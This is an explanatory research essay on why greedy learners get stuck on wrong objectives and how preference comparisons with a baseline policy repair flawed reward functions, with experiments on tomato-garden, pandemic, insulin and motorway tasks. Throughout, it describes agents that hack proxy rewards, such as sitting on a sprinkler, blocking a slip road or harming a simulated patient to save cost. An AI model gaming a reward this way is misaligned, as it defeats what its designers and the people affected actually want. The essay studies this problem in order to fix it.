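Economists and statisticians found this trap much earlier in *dynamic pricing*, where a seller learns about demand from the prices it charges. Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units a day at price p. Its revenue, p(10 − p), is highest at a price of 5, where it earns 25. If the shop instead believes that demand is 16 − 4p, it computes a best price of 2 and expects to sell 8 units. True demand at that price is also 8, so the sales match the shop's mistaken belief and it keeps earning 16 a day. As Bastani and colleagues recount, several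 studies proved that a greedy seller settles on such an "uninformative price" with positive probability. Lai and Robbins had found a related failure in control problems in 1982. Banihashem and colleagues note that these older results show only that the probability is positive, not how large it is.

In pricing, changes in demand can get the seller unstuck, because they move the best-looking price and so the seller sees sales at more than one price. Contexts can help a bandit learner in a similar way. Slivkins and colleagues extend the definition of a decoy to contexts by replacing the option with a policy, which picks an option for each context. A decoy must then give the correct reward in every context for the policy that is optimal under it, which is a much harder condition to meet.

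In some linear problems, each option has its own list of possible feature vectors, all options share one set of weights, and every combination of vectors from the lists can occur. Such a problem has no decoy if each list spans the feature space. If the vectors a policy has chosen so far don't span the space, every list contains a vector outside their span, and in some context all the options show such a vector at once. Whatever the policy picks there, it learns something new about the weights. Repeating this eventually reveals all of them, however bad the policy is. The argument holds even if the vectors vary only slightly, which helps explain why Kannan and colleagues needed only a little random noise.

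If the contexts don't cover every feature direction, there can again be decoys, which are wrong objectives that the learner's own choices never correct. Suppose only one option has a certain feature, whose true weight is +1, and the other options always give rewards below 1. A learner that sets the weight at −1 never picks this option. The other options provide no information about the feature, so the learner never corrects the weight.

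Contexts usually don't help in Lipschitz problems, and Slivkins and colleagues find that almost all of these problems have decoys. Smoothness lets the learner draw conclusions only about options and contexts close to those it has tried, so varied data about one option may leave another entirely unknown. The researchers conclude that greedy learning seems to need both varied contexts and a reward with a fixed set of parameters, so that data from one place can correct predictions about distant ones.

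### Success says little about the greedy learner

The successes have very little to do with being greedy. Slivkins and colleagues call an algorithm *information-aware* if it never takes an option or policy once its data have established that choice's reward and shown, given the candidates, that it is suboptimal. Almost any sensible algorithm qualifies, though one that always picks the same option and ignores the results does not. Without a decoy, every information-aware algorithm has sublinear regret, because it drops each bad choice after trying it enough times to learn that it is suboptimal.

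However, two algorithms can both have sublinear regret even if one learns thousands of times faster than the other. Γ can also be so small that the regret bound means little for any realistic number of rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that greedy learning is as good as exploring whenever there is no decoy.

A problem with a decoy can still be easy for a learner that explores. In the example with candidates *f\** and *f′*, a few dozen tries of A would usually be enough to tell 0.7 from 0.3. If *f\** is true, these tries lose no reward, since A is the best option. Slivkins and colleagues use a similar pair of candidates to show that greedy learning can fail where the best exploring algorithm loses almost no reward to gather its information.

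### How likely is the trap?

Slivkins and colleagues stress that the probability of getting stuck may be very small. Their lower bound on it is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), so halving the decoy's function gap, Γ, quadruples the exponent. A bound of e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, would fall to e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The true probability may be far higher, because the proof covers only one kind of bad luck. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins point out that strong lower bounds exist almost only for problems with two options.

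Any positive probability of getting stuck makes expected regret linear, but this matters only if the learner runs long enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 0.3 per round gives an expected loss of 0.0003 over a million rounds. In the opening example, where the probability is 0.12, the expected loss over the same period is 36,000. Under the theorem, both problems have linear regret, though only the second is a practical concern.

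Bastani and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that greedy learning succeeds. The bound holds for any number of options and doesn't require covariate diversity. They assume that each option is either the best by more than h for some sufficiently varied group of cases, or worse than the best by more than h in every case. The learner starts with m random tries of each option.

If all the estimated weights stay close enough to the true weights, every predicted reward is within h/2 of the true reward. Errors that small can't change which of two options looks better when their true rewards differ by more than h, so the learner never takes an option that is worse than the best one by more than h. The learner also keeps choosing each useful option in the cases where it is clearly best, and those cases vary enough to improve the option's estimate. Its regret is then of order log T.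 The remaining step is to bound the probability that the estimates stay close from the start.

Their bound on this probability is higher, or at least no lower, under these conditions:

- There is less noise in the rewards.
- There are fewer options.
- The learner starts with more tries of each option.
- The margin h is wider.
- Each useful option is clearly best for a larger and more varied group of cases.

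As the noise goes to zero, the learner succeeds whenever the initial tries of each option cover all the features. These conditions all make the learner less likely to drop a good option early.

Bastani and colleagues found in simulations that greedy learning succeeds much more often than the numerical bounds guarantee. They also tested it on real medical classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems, and averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the patients. Greedy learning was among the best methods on recordings of brain activity and of eye movements. But on fetal heart-rate data, with three classes and 35 features, it got stuck and on average did not converge to the best policy. Exploration seemed necessary in nearly all of those runs.

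### When the feedback is richer, or is only a preference

In the tomato garden, the designer can see where the agent went as well as the reward it received. Slivkins and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases. In each round the learner picks a policy and receives a reward and any other observations, such as the whole trajectory. A candidate is now a full model of the reward and observations that each policy produces. The greedy learner selects the model under which its data are most probable and follows the policy that is best under that model.

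A decoy must now predict the correct distribution of rewards and observations together. Extra observations can expose a wrong model that gets the average reward right. For example, a shop that sees the sales of each product can reject a model that gets only the total right. The theorem is otherwise the same, provided no model gives an outcome a vastly higher probability than another model. But the proven probability of getting stuck shrinks exponentially with the number of policies, so the bound is practically zero for a realistic agent.

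The extension still assumes that the learner observes the reward. Slivkins and colleagues explicitly exclude problems where it doesn't. Learning from preferences is one of these problems, because a rater says which run is better but not what either is worth. The theorem therefore doesn't cover preference comparisons, but a similar result seems plausible, because the proof compares how probable each model makes the data, and preference labels have probabilities too.

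Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference probabilities depend only on differences in return. A wrong reward function will therefore not be corrected if its optimal policy leads only to comparisons where it gets those differences right, even if it gets the returns themselves wrong. A learner that observes rewards can't get stuck this way. For example, if the learned reward overrates every sprinkler run by the same amount, observing the true reward would reveal the error at once, but comparing sprinkler runs with each other never will.

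Comparing the learner's tomato runs with those of a baseline policy can get the learner unstuck. But this doesn't help if the reward function is wrong only in the top half of the garden and neither policy goes there.

A small probability of getting stuck is also less reassuring for reward correction than for bandits. In the theorems, a learner gets stuck because its first results happen to be misleading, but in reward correction the designer's initial proxy reward may already be a decoy. If it wrongly penalises the top half of the garden, the first agent will avoid that half even without bad luck.

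## Which errors does a comparison with a baseline policy expose?

If a wrong reward keeps the agent out of part of the garden, a second policy that does go there can supply the missing behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on this in their loop of training, comparing and refitting, which they call Preference-Based Reward Repair. With g for the learned correction, the agent in each round trains on

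repaired reward = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Here s is the state before a step, a is the action, and s′ is the state that follows. The correction is a neural network. Without its optional exploration step, the method compares the current policy only with the baseline.

### Lowering what the rater rejected

In the earlier example of a sprinkler run overrated by four points relative to a tomato run, the cross-entropy loss gave no reason to lower the one rather than raise the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties that supply a reason. Write g(A) for the total correction along run A, with later steps counting slightly less. The loss is

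L = L_pref + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the three parts are as follows.

- L_pref is the cross-entropy loss of the repaired reward over all the preferences.
- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original proxy already ranked as the rater did. It is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over those pairs, so it discourages any change to either run.
- L⁻ covers the pairs that the original proxy ranked wrongly. It is the average of g(preferred run)², so it discourages changes to the preferred run and leaves the rejected run free.

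In the sprinkler example, adding four points to the tomato run gives a penalty of 16, and splitting the change evenly between the two runs gives a penalty of 4. Taking all four points off the sprinkler run gives no penalty, so the program makes that change. Steps that both runs take at the same time add the same amount to each return, so changing their reward can't alter the ranking. The program therefore has to correct the reward on steps where the runs differ, such as standing on the sprinkler.

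The penalties reflect a guess that designers tend to make rewards too generous, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue is the cause of most known cases of reward hacking. In a racing game, for example, an agent circled through the same checkpoints forever because the designer had underestimated how the small rewards for passing them would add up. Lowering the reward for the rejected run also avoids giving credit to the baseline's mistakes, which happens when a program raises the reward for the baseline's whole run. The researchers saw this when they removed both penalties.

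The guess may be wrong, so the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows. If the labels consistently support a higher reward somewhere, g can eventually provide it.

### Two problems with four states

Two small problems, modeled on the appendix of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' paper, show where this method succeeds and where it falls short. The agent chooses once among four states, and the baseline always goes to s3.

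| State | Proxy reward | True reward, problem 1 | True reward, problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| s3 (baseline) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In problem 1, the proxy is wrong only about s1. It rates s1 at 10, the highest rating, so the first agent goes there. The rater compares s1 with s3 and prefers s3. The L⁻ penalty keeps s3 at 2, so the program lowers s1 until its rating is below 2. The highest rating is then the 5 for s4, so the next agent goes there and reaches the best state after one comparison, although the rater had not yet seen s4.

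The outcome depends on how the correction is divided between s1 and s3. The proxy reward is 8 higher for s1 than for s3, but the true reward is 2 higher for s3, so the correction has to shift the difference by 10. If the program split this evenly, s1 would fall to 5 and s3 would rise to 7. The next agent would then go to s3, as the baseline does. Comparing s3 with itself would give no new information, so the agent would stay at a true reward of 2 when 5 was available.

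Problem 2 is the same except that s2 is truly worth 8. The first round is unchanged, and the second agent goes to s4. The rater prefers s4 to s3, as the proxy predicts, so the program changes nothing. The agent stays at s4, which is better than the baseline but 3 short of the best. More labels don't help, even from a rater whose answers convey the size of the gap, because the repaired reward already puts s4 ahead of s3 by the true gap of 3. The repaired reward works like a decoy in a bandit problem, because acting on it produces only data that confirm it.

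A baseline that goes to s2 would have exposed the error. The rater prefers s2 to s1, so the program lowers s1's rating below 1. The next agent goes to s4, which also loses to s2, so the program lowers s4's rating below 1. The same then happens to s3. After three comparisons, s2 has the highest rating, which is still only 1. The agent now behaves optimally, but the reward has become wrong about s3 and s4, so reusing it where s2 is out of reach might produce poor behaviour.

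### Why undervaluing errors last longer

Training leads an agent towards behaviour that the reward overvalues, so the rater can see those errors in what the agent does. Because training also leads the agent away from behaviour that the reward undervalues, the rater sees that behaviour only if the baseline policy displays it.

The same asymmetry affects people who learn from experience. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Someone who returns only to options that seemed good will correct mistaken good impressions but not mistaken bad ones. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if the learner still tries bad-looking options, but less often. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) shows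 that the bias also affects ε-greedy, an algorithm that explores a little. Under some conditions, it ends up always choosing a riskless option because it undersamples the risky one after bad draws. Adding an optimism term to its estimates removes the bias.

A proxy that overrates behaviours can have the same effect as such an optimism term. Suppose the proxy never understates any behaviour's lead over the baseline, and the labels have corrected the agent's own rated lead to its true value. The agent picked the behaviour with the highest rating, so no other behaviour has a larger rated lead. The other behaviours' true leads are no larger than their rated leads, so none of them is truly better than the agent's. Problem 2 violates the first condition, because the proxy rates s2 one point below the baseline when it is really six points above.

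The argument also requires labels that show how much better one state is than another, not just which is better. Suppose the proxy ratings for s1 through s4 are 10, 4, 2 and 5, and the true rewards are 0, 4, 2 and 3. After one correction the agent moves to s4, which the proxy overvalues by 2. A noiseless rater always prefers s4 to the baseline's s3, as the proxy predicts, so the agent never moves on to the better s2. The error goes uncorrected because it doesn't push the agent below the baseline.

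A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model would prefer s4 only 73 per cent of the time, whereas the proxy predicts 95 per cent. Fitting the proxy to those answers narrows the gap and can bring s4's rating below s2's rating of 4. Some noise in the labels is therefore useful, because the frequency of each answer provides information that a perfectly consistent rater's answers would not.

In the four-state problems, the agent always finds the highest-rated state. Real training may not, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how much depends on where it starts. They analyse policy-gradient training, which shifts a model's probabilities towards outputs that score above its current average. Their theory covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. It sorts errors by their effect on the true reward during training:

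- Rating a bad output above the best one is harmful, because it can cause reward hacking. Even a middling rating for a bad output can slow training, if the model starts out more likely to produce that output than the best one.
- A wrong rating below the model's initial average score is usually harmless, since training moves probability away from that output anyway. The exception is when the output is the best one.
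- An error about an output that the model almost never produces has little effect.
- Rating a mediocre output too low can help. In one simulation the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre output started out much more likely than the best, a model trained on the true rewards settled on it and stalled for a long time. When the proxy rated the mediocre output at −1, the model went straight to the best.

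These results support Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' decision to focus on overvalued behaviour. But they concern only the damage an error does in one training run. If the model almost never produces an overvalued output, the error does no damage in that run, but the rater also never sees the output in a comparison. The error may still matter later, because under Shang and colleagues' guarantee, the initial probability at which an output is provably harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. Someone who trains for longer on a repaired reward may therefore run into an error that the repair missed.

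Measures of misalignment can also miss undervaluing errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy rates some state and action far above their true reward. It measures a policy's misalignment as the proxy's average error over the states and actions the policy visits. By this measure, the agent that stops at s4 in problem 2 has zero misalignment, because the proxy is right about s4.

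### A guarantee against doing worse than the baseline

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the current policy is the same as in the previous round, its expected true return is at least as high as the baseline's. The proof uses *trajectory regret*, which measures the mistakes in a single run. It is different from a learner's regret, which adds up losses over many rounds of learning. For a run τ,

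regret(τ) = Σ γᵗ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)].

V\*(s_t) is the expected return from state s_t with perfect play. Q\*(s_t, a_t) is the expected return from taking the agent's action a_t and then playing perfectly. The factor γᵗ makes later steps count slightly less. If every action is optimal, the regret is zero, even when bad luck makes the return low.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The rater always prefers the run with less trajectory regret under the true reward and never makes a mistake. The program fits the reward using this same model of the rater.
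- Training finds a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward.
- All runs begin in the same state, and each policy can produce only finitely many. The rater compares every possible run of the current policy with every possible run of the baseline.
- The fitted reward agrees with every label. For this to be possible, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ must fade to zero.

The proof then takes four steps.

1. The policy hasn't changed since the last round, so the data behind the latest fit already include comparisons of all its runs with all the baseline's.
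2. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward. The baseline's runs have zero or more.
3. The repaired reward agrees with every label, and the labels follow true regret. Under the true reward, too, no run of the current policy has more regret than any run of the baseline.
4. A policy's average regret is the difference between the best possible expected return and its own. The current policy's expected return is therefore at least as high as the baseline's.

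The program keeps all its data, so the same steps apply to a policy that comes back after several rounds. The theorem does not limit how many rounds may pass before the policy comes back.

Comparing every possible run is a very strong assumption. With four moves and 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in the garden, while the experiment sampled 19 runs from each policy per round. If the baseline moved at random, its possible runs would include a few with zero regret. Step 3 would then require the current policy's runs to have zero regret too, so the agent would be optimal. Under the theorem's assumptions, a random baseline would make deliberate exploration unnecessary, but only because the rater had already judged practically everything an agent could do.

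The assumption about how people judge runs has some support. Most work on learning from preferences assumes that raters add up the reward they see in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, note that later research casts doubt on this and proposes that raters judge by regret instead. Suppose an agent walks towards a dry tomato in one clip and away from it in another. Neither clip contains any reward, but a person would probably prefer the first, which has less regret.

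Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear whether people judge whole runs this way. Calculating regret took too much computation in their experiments, so they labelled pairs by return. A wrong model of the rater can lead the program to learn a poor reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can be influenced to answer more as the model assumes.

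The theorem guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the baseline, which is the lowest standard for a corrected objective. It doesn't ensure near-optimal behaviour, since an agent at s4 in Problem 2 satisfies the theorem while earning 5 out of a possible 8. It also doesn't ensure that the method recovers the true reward where it matters, because the rating of s2 stays at 1.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also derive a result about *unhackable* rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The repaired reward is unhackable only for a choice between the current policy and the baseline. In problem 2, switching from s2 to s4 raises the repaired reward from 1 to 5 but lowers the true reward from 8 to 5.

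### One comparison in place of n/2

Comparing with a baseline can also reduce the number of labels needed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove this by extending problem 1 to n states. The proxy rates s1 highest and the truly best state second, and the baseline goes to another state that is better than s1. As before, one comparison lowers the rating of s1, and the agent then goes to the best state.

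The alternative method in the proof compares two states chosen at random, which gives no useful information unless one of them is s1. Each comparison includes s1 with probability 2/n, so it takes n/2 comparisons on average to get a useful one. With 1,000 states, that is 500 comparisons instead of one.

The construction is very favourable to the repair method because the proxy ranks only one state above the best one. If the proxy ranked ten bad states above the best one, the method could need ten comparisons, with a new agent trained before each. If the proxy ranked the best state below another state that beats the baseline, as in problem 2, the method might never lead the agent to the best state.

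The alternative is also weak. Much of the saving comes from always including the current policy in the comparison, which doesn't require a fixed baseline. If most states are better than s1, comparing the current policy with a random state would usually work just as well.

### What the baseline has to provide

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also studied the garden without baseline comparisons, using Residual Reward Modeling, a method by Cao and colleagues that learns a correction to the proxy but compares the current policy's runs only with one another. The first agent heads for the sprinkler, and there are three tomatoes on the way. The simulated rater prefers runs that visit more of these tomatoes, so the program raises the reward for their cells, which gives the next agent more reason to take the same route. Although each label is accurate, the labels keep adjusting the reward in this one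 region, and the tomatoes in the top half never enter a comparison.

Cao and colleagues had good results with this method on robot tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the proxies in those tasks already led the agent partway towards the real goal, so that its own runs included useful behaviour.

A baseline helps if it does something that the current policy doesn't and a rater can tell which is better. It can be poor in absolute terms, but when labels are noiseless it has to be better than the flawed behaviour. Suppose the baseline in problem 1 went to a fifth state with a true reward of −1 and a proxy rating of 0. The rater would agree with the proxy that s1 is better, so the agent would stay there. This would satisfy the theorem, since s1's true reward of 0 is better than −1, but the agent would be in the worst of the original four states.

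When the proxy is badly wrong, a baseline that beats the resulting agent is easy to find. A random policy will probably water more tomatoes than one that stands on the sprinkler. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, a randomly initialised baseline worked about as well as a realistic one. They conclude that a baseline's performance matters less than which states and actions it covers compared with the current policy.

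Keeping the baseline fixed also gives every round the same point of comparison. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the learner compares each of its trajectories with one from a fixed policy, such as an approved controller or a pretrained model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that beats the baseline 88 per cent of the time is 2 points better than it, and one that wins 95 per cent of the time is 3 points better. The program can therefore rank the two policies even if no rater has compared them directly.

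Telling policies apart by comparing them with a baseline becomes harder as the agent improves. A policy 5 points above the baseline loses about one comparison in 150, and a policy 8 points above it loses about one in 3,000, so it takes hundreds of labels to distinguish them. Comparison with a poor baseline can expose gross errors in early rounds, but later it reveals little about which of two good policies is better.

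## How well did baseline comparisons repair flawed rewards in experiments?

In experiments, the repaired rewards always did at least as well as the baseline, though that is a weak requirement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their loop on four simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that leads an agent to behave badly. In three tasks, the loop reached good behaviour with fewer labels than any alternative that they tried. In the fourth, motorway merging, learning a reward from scratch worked about as well.

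### Four tasks with flawed proxies

Three of the tasks come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Its faulty proxies give the right goals the wrong weights, count only part of the situation, or replace a goal with a different measure of it. The fourth task is the tomato garden.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent learns to do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
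| Pandemic lockdowns, 192 steps | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Keeps strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | Imitation of governments' actual policies |
| Insulin dosing, 5,760 steps | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Saves money and harms the patient | Imitation of a few runs of a standard automatic controller |
| Motorway merging, 300 steps | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Blocks the slip road with self-driving cars so that motorway traffic flows fast | Imitation of a few runs of a model of human drivers |
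| Tomato garden, 100 steps | Gives extra reward at the sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | A policy that visits only three of the nine tomatoes |

In each round, the simulated rater labelled 361 comparisons in each of the garden and motorway tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Large batches reduce the number of rounds, each of which requires training a new agent. The labels contain less information than their number suggests, because each run appears in many pairs. For example, the 6,241 pandemic labels come from 158 runs.

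To compare results across tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescaled each agent's true return so that 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches an agent trained directly on the true reward. Their graphs cut off anything below −1. They first ran each method with three random seeds and later added six more.

In three of the tasks, every method started each round of training from a copy of the baseline's network, so even the methods that don't use the baseline for comparison got some help from it. In the garden task, every method had to start from a randomly initialized network, because an agent that started from the baseline didn't learn to exploit the sprinkler.

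### Keeping the agent close to the baseline

One alternative uses the baseline as a constraint and needs no labels. Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise

proxy return − λ · √χ²,

where χ² is zero if the agent visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the baseline, and grows quickly as the agent does things the baseline rarely does. Their theory sets λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the baseline and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward there. A perfect correlation gives a λ of zero and leaves the agent free, while a correlation of 0.6 gives a λ of 0.8σ.

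Language-model training usually penalises a model for choosing different actions from the baseline, but this can fail when small differences add up. An insulin policy that gives slightly less insulin than the baseline at every step takes nearly the same actions, yet the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. In the insulin task, penalising differences in the states visited led to a large improvement over the baseline, while penalising differences in actions led to none.

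The table gives the median true reward over five seeds in Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests. The constrained agent is the best of those trained with several types and strengths of constraint.

| Task | Proxy alone | Baseline | Best constrained agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Motorway (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
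| Garden | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the constrained agent scores about 0.21 in the pandemic task, 0.86 in the insulin task and 0.84 on the motorway. It scores above 1 in the garden, since training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy. An agent trained on the proxy alone scores about −18 in the insulin task and −41 on the motorway, so cutting the graphs off at −1 can hide very large differences between bad agents.

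The constraint works well when the baseline is already good. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee covers only agents that do things the baseline sometimes does, so it doesn't cover an agent that waters tomatoes the baseline leaves dry. A newer, more cautious version, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), trains the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In experiments, it gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in states the baseline never visits. The worst case there can be arbitrarily bad, so the agent has a strong incentive to avoid those states.

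Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose tasks and baselines where staying close to the baseline would not be enough. They gave the constraint method an advantage by using the true reward to pick its type and strength, but their repair loop still did better. Two other methods combined the constraint with labels comparing the agent and the baseline, and these also did worse than the repair loop. Constraining the agent to stay close to the previous round's agent instead of the fixed baseline did not substantially improve results. Comparisons with the baseline are therefore of limited use if the agent can't move far enough from the baseline to act on them.

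### Results against the other methods

The remaining two competing methods used active selection. One learned a reward from scratch with five reward models and sent the rater the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Its candidates included runs from both the baseline and the current policy. The other, Residual Reward Modeling, chose pairs only from the current policy's runs.

After two rounds of labels, the repair loop performed much better than every other method in the pandemic, insulin and garden tasks, and as well as learning from scratch in the motorway task. By the end of the label budget, it matched or beat every other method in all four tasks. Its performance was also steadier in every task except insulin. Some of the other methods eventually did as well, but their agents' performance rose and fell from round to round, and a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't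 know when to stop.

The nine-seed analysis discards the two best and two worst seeds in each round and averages the other five. In every task except the motorway, the repair loop was significantly better than each rival in at least one round. This test is lenient because each round gives another chance to pass it. But no rival was significantly better than the repair loop in any round after labelling began, and from the second round on, the loop's average was at least as high as every rival's in all four tasks. Except in the garden task, the extra seeds covered fewer rounds than the original experiment, so the evidence is stronger for the loop's early lead than for the final results.

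### Why the agent's own runs were not enough

Residual Reward Modeling did poorly in the garden even after many labels, because each round only raised the reward for the three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler. Nearly every run ends at the sprinkler, so both runs in a pair collect its extra reward, and the labels provide little evidence that this reward is too high. Choosing the most uncertain pairs doesn't help, because every run in the pool is from the same part of the garden.

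The same method did very well on robots. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested it on eight simulated tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a door. They started from a rough reward, for example one that increases as the robot's hand nears the object, and learned a correction from preferences. When the simulated rater gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, the robot pressed the button in 99 per cent of attempts with a hand-written starting reward and in 16 per cent without one. On a real robot arm, after 600,000 steps of simulated training, a policy trained with the corrected reward picked up a block and moved it to a target in 85 per cent of attempts, while one trained with a reward learned from scratch never succeeded.

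Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the starting rewards already led the robots partway to the goal. If so, the robots' own runs would include partial successes for the rater to prefer, since a hand that keeps approaching a button will sometimes push it. An agent at the sprinkler produces no such partial successes.

This explanation is plausible, but one of Cao and colleagues' own tests suggests it is incomplete. They reversed the sign of the starting reward, so it penalised progress towards the goal. An agent trained on the reversed reward alone failed, but with the learned correction it still reached 100 per cent success on the button task. In a door-unlocking task, however, the reversed reward made learning slower than starting from scratch.

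Other differences between the experiments may also matter. Cao and colleagues' rater compared 50-step clips from the agent's stored experience, which included the varied and clumsy behaviour of early training. In the button and door tasks, the rater received a new batch every 5,000 training steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took whole runs from agents that had finished a round of training, when much of that variety may have disappeared.

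The limit on the correction's size could be another factor. Cao and colleagues restrict the correction to between −1 and 1 per step, and they rescale any much larger starting reward because the correction couldn't otherwise cancel it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept this limit when they tested the method, so the correction could not have fully removed any error larger than 1 per step.

### Why learning from scratch led to standing on a tomato

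The learner that started from scratch rewarded every entry into a tomato cell, so its agent stayed at one plant. It made this mistake even after about 1,800 labels. Its reward fits the labels because a run that visits five different tomatoes scores higher under it than one that visits two.

Entering a tomato cell is valuable only as a means of watering a plant, but the learned reward assigns value to entering the cell itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes this kind of error in general terms and shows, in a simple example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead an agent to do very badly by the true reward.

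Selecting uncertain pairs did not prevent the error. Disagreement among five models can reveal a mistake only if some of them avoid it, and models that learn from the same labels may all make it. The agent's performance rose and fell as new labels arrived, because small changes in the reward function could produce very different behaviour.

In the garden, the repair loop started with a nearly correct proxy. The proxy already rewards only the first visit to each tomato, and its only flaw is the extra reward at the sprinkler. The comparison with learning from scratch therefore measures the benefit of starting with this proxy as well as the benefit of baseline comparisons.

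### Which parts of the method matter

One experiment came closest to isolating the effect of where pairs come from. It gave Residual Reward Modeling the repair loop's loss function, so the two methods shared both a proxy and a loss. Residual Reward Modeling, which used only the agent's own runs, still needed more labels than the repair loop in every task except the motorway.

Switching to the standard cross-entropy loss made the repair loop less stable and reduced the true reward it earned in all four tasks. In the garden, later agents copied the baseline's route and ignored the tomatoes on the right-hand side. Removing just one of the two penalties hurt performance only in the pandemic and insulin tasks.

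Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also varied the source of the pairs. Switching to a randomly initialised baseline made little difference. Taking both runs from the current policy in half the pairs made early results worse in the garden and pandemic tasks and later results worse in the insulin task, but in the pandemic task this mixture eventually did better than baseline comparisons alone. Comparisons between two of the agent's own runs may therefore become more useful once the gross errors are gone and the baseline is easy to beat.

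Several tests used proxies that undervalue good behaviour, which the loss function is not designed for:

- In the garden, a proxy that also penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes took more labels to repair, but the agent eventually became nearly optimal.
- On the motorway, a proxy with no reward for speed needed only one round of labels.
- In the pandemic task, the proxy had a penalty for critical cases 20 times too small. The loop repaired this as well, but the test is less direct, because such a proxy overrates bad outbreaks and undervalues careful policies only by comparison.
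- The original insulin proxy already undervalues good treatment, because good treatment costs more.

These results are better than the four-state examples might suggest, since an undervalued state in those examples could stay hidden forever. The results may be better because behaviours overlap in a realistic task. An agent heading for one tomato may cross a cell that the proxy wrongly penalises, which gives the rater a chance to correct the penalty.

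The loop failed when the proxy was a random neural network with no information about the task. In the garden, it never came close to optimal behaviour when it started from such a proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

The final tests checked whether new agents could be trained on the repaired rewards. Agents with different random seeds reached near-optimal performance in the pandemic, insulin and motorway tasks. Training for longer than in the repair rounds gave the same or better results in the pandemic and motorway tasks, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated. The repaired insulin reward could produce a good policy, but it evidently still had errors that agents had not found during the repair and that longer training could expose. The researchers advise training new agents on a repaired reward for no longer than the agents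 that helped to repair it.

### Would deliberate exploration have helped?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two forms of deliberate exploration to the learner that starts from scratch. In the first, an agent trains before any labelling to reach as many different states as possible, and its runs join the pool of candidates. The second also adds a bonus for visiting states where the reward is uncertain, which falls to zero by the time half the labels are used. The repair loop still had better early results in every environment except the motorway, where the version with the bonus matched it after one batch of labels.

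The researchers suspect that such bonuses waste labels when most states are bad and some mistakes are irreversible. In the insulin simulator, for example, a patient's death can't be undone during a run. Other researchers developed these bonuses for robot tasks in which mistakes are easier to recover from, since a robot that misses a button can usually try again.

In this experiment, the bonuses went to the learner that had no proxy, so the result doesn't show that exploration is useless for repairing one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the techniques compatible with their loop but leave combining them to future work. They did run the loop with its exploration fallback switched on, in three randomly generated problems with six states each. Regret grew more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds, as their theory predicts. To get this result, they had to shrink the theory's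 margin of uncertainty drastically, because at full size it would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds. Computing the fallback was intractable in the four main tasks.

### What simulated raters leave untested

The simulated rater always knows the true reward, but a person watching the garden through the agent's sensors would see the tomatoes as watered whenever the agent stood at the sprinkler, and might well prefer those runs.

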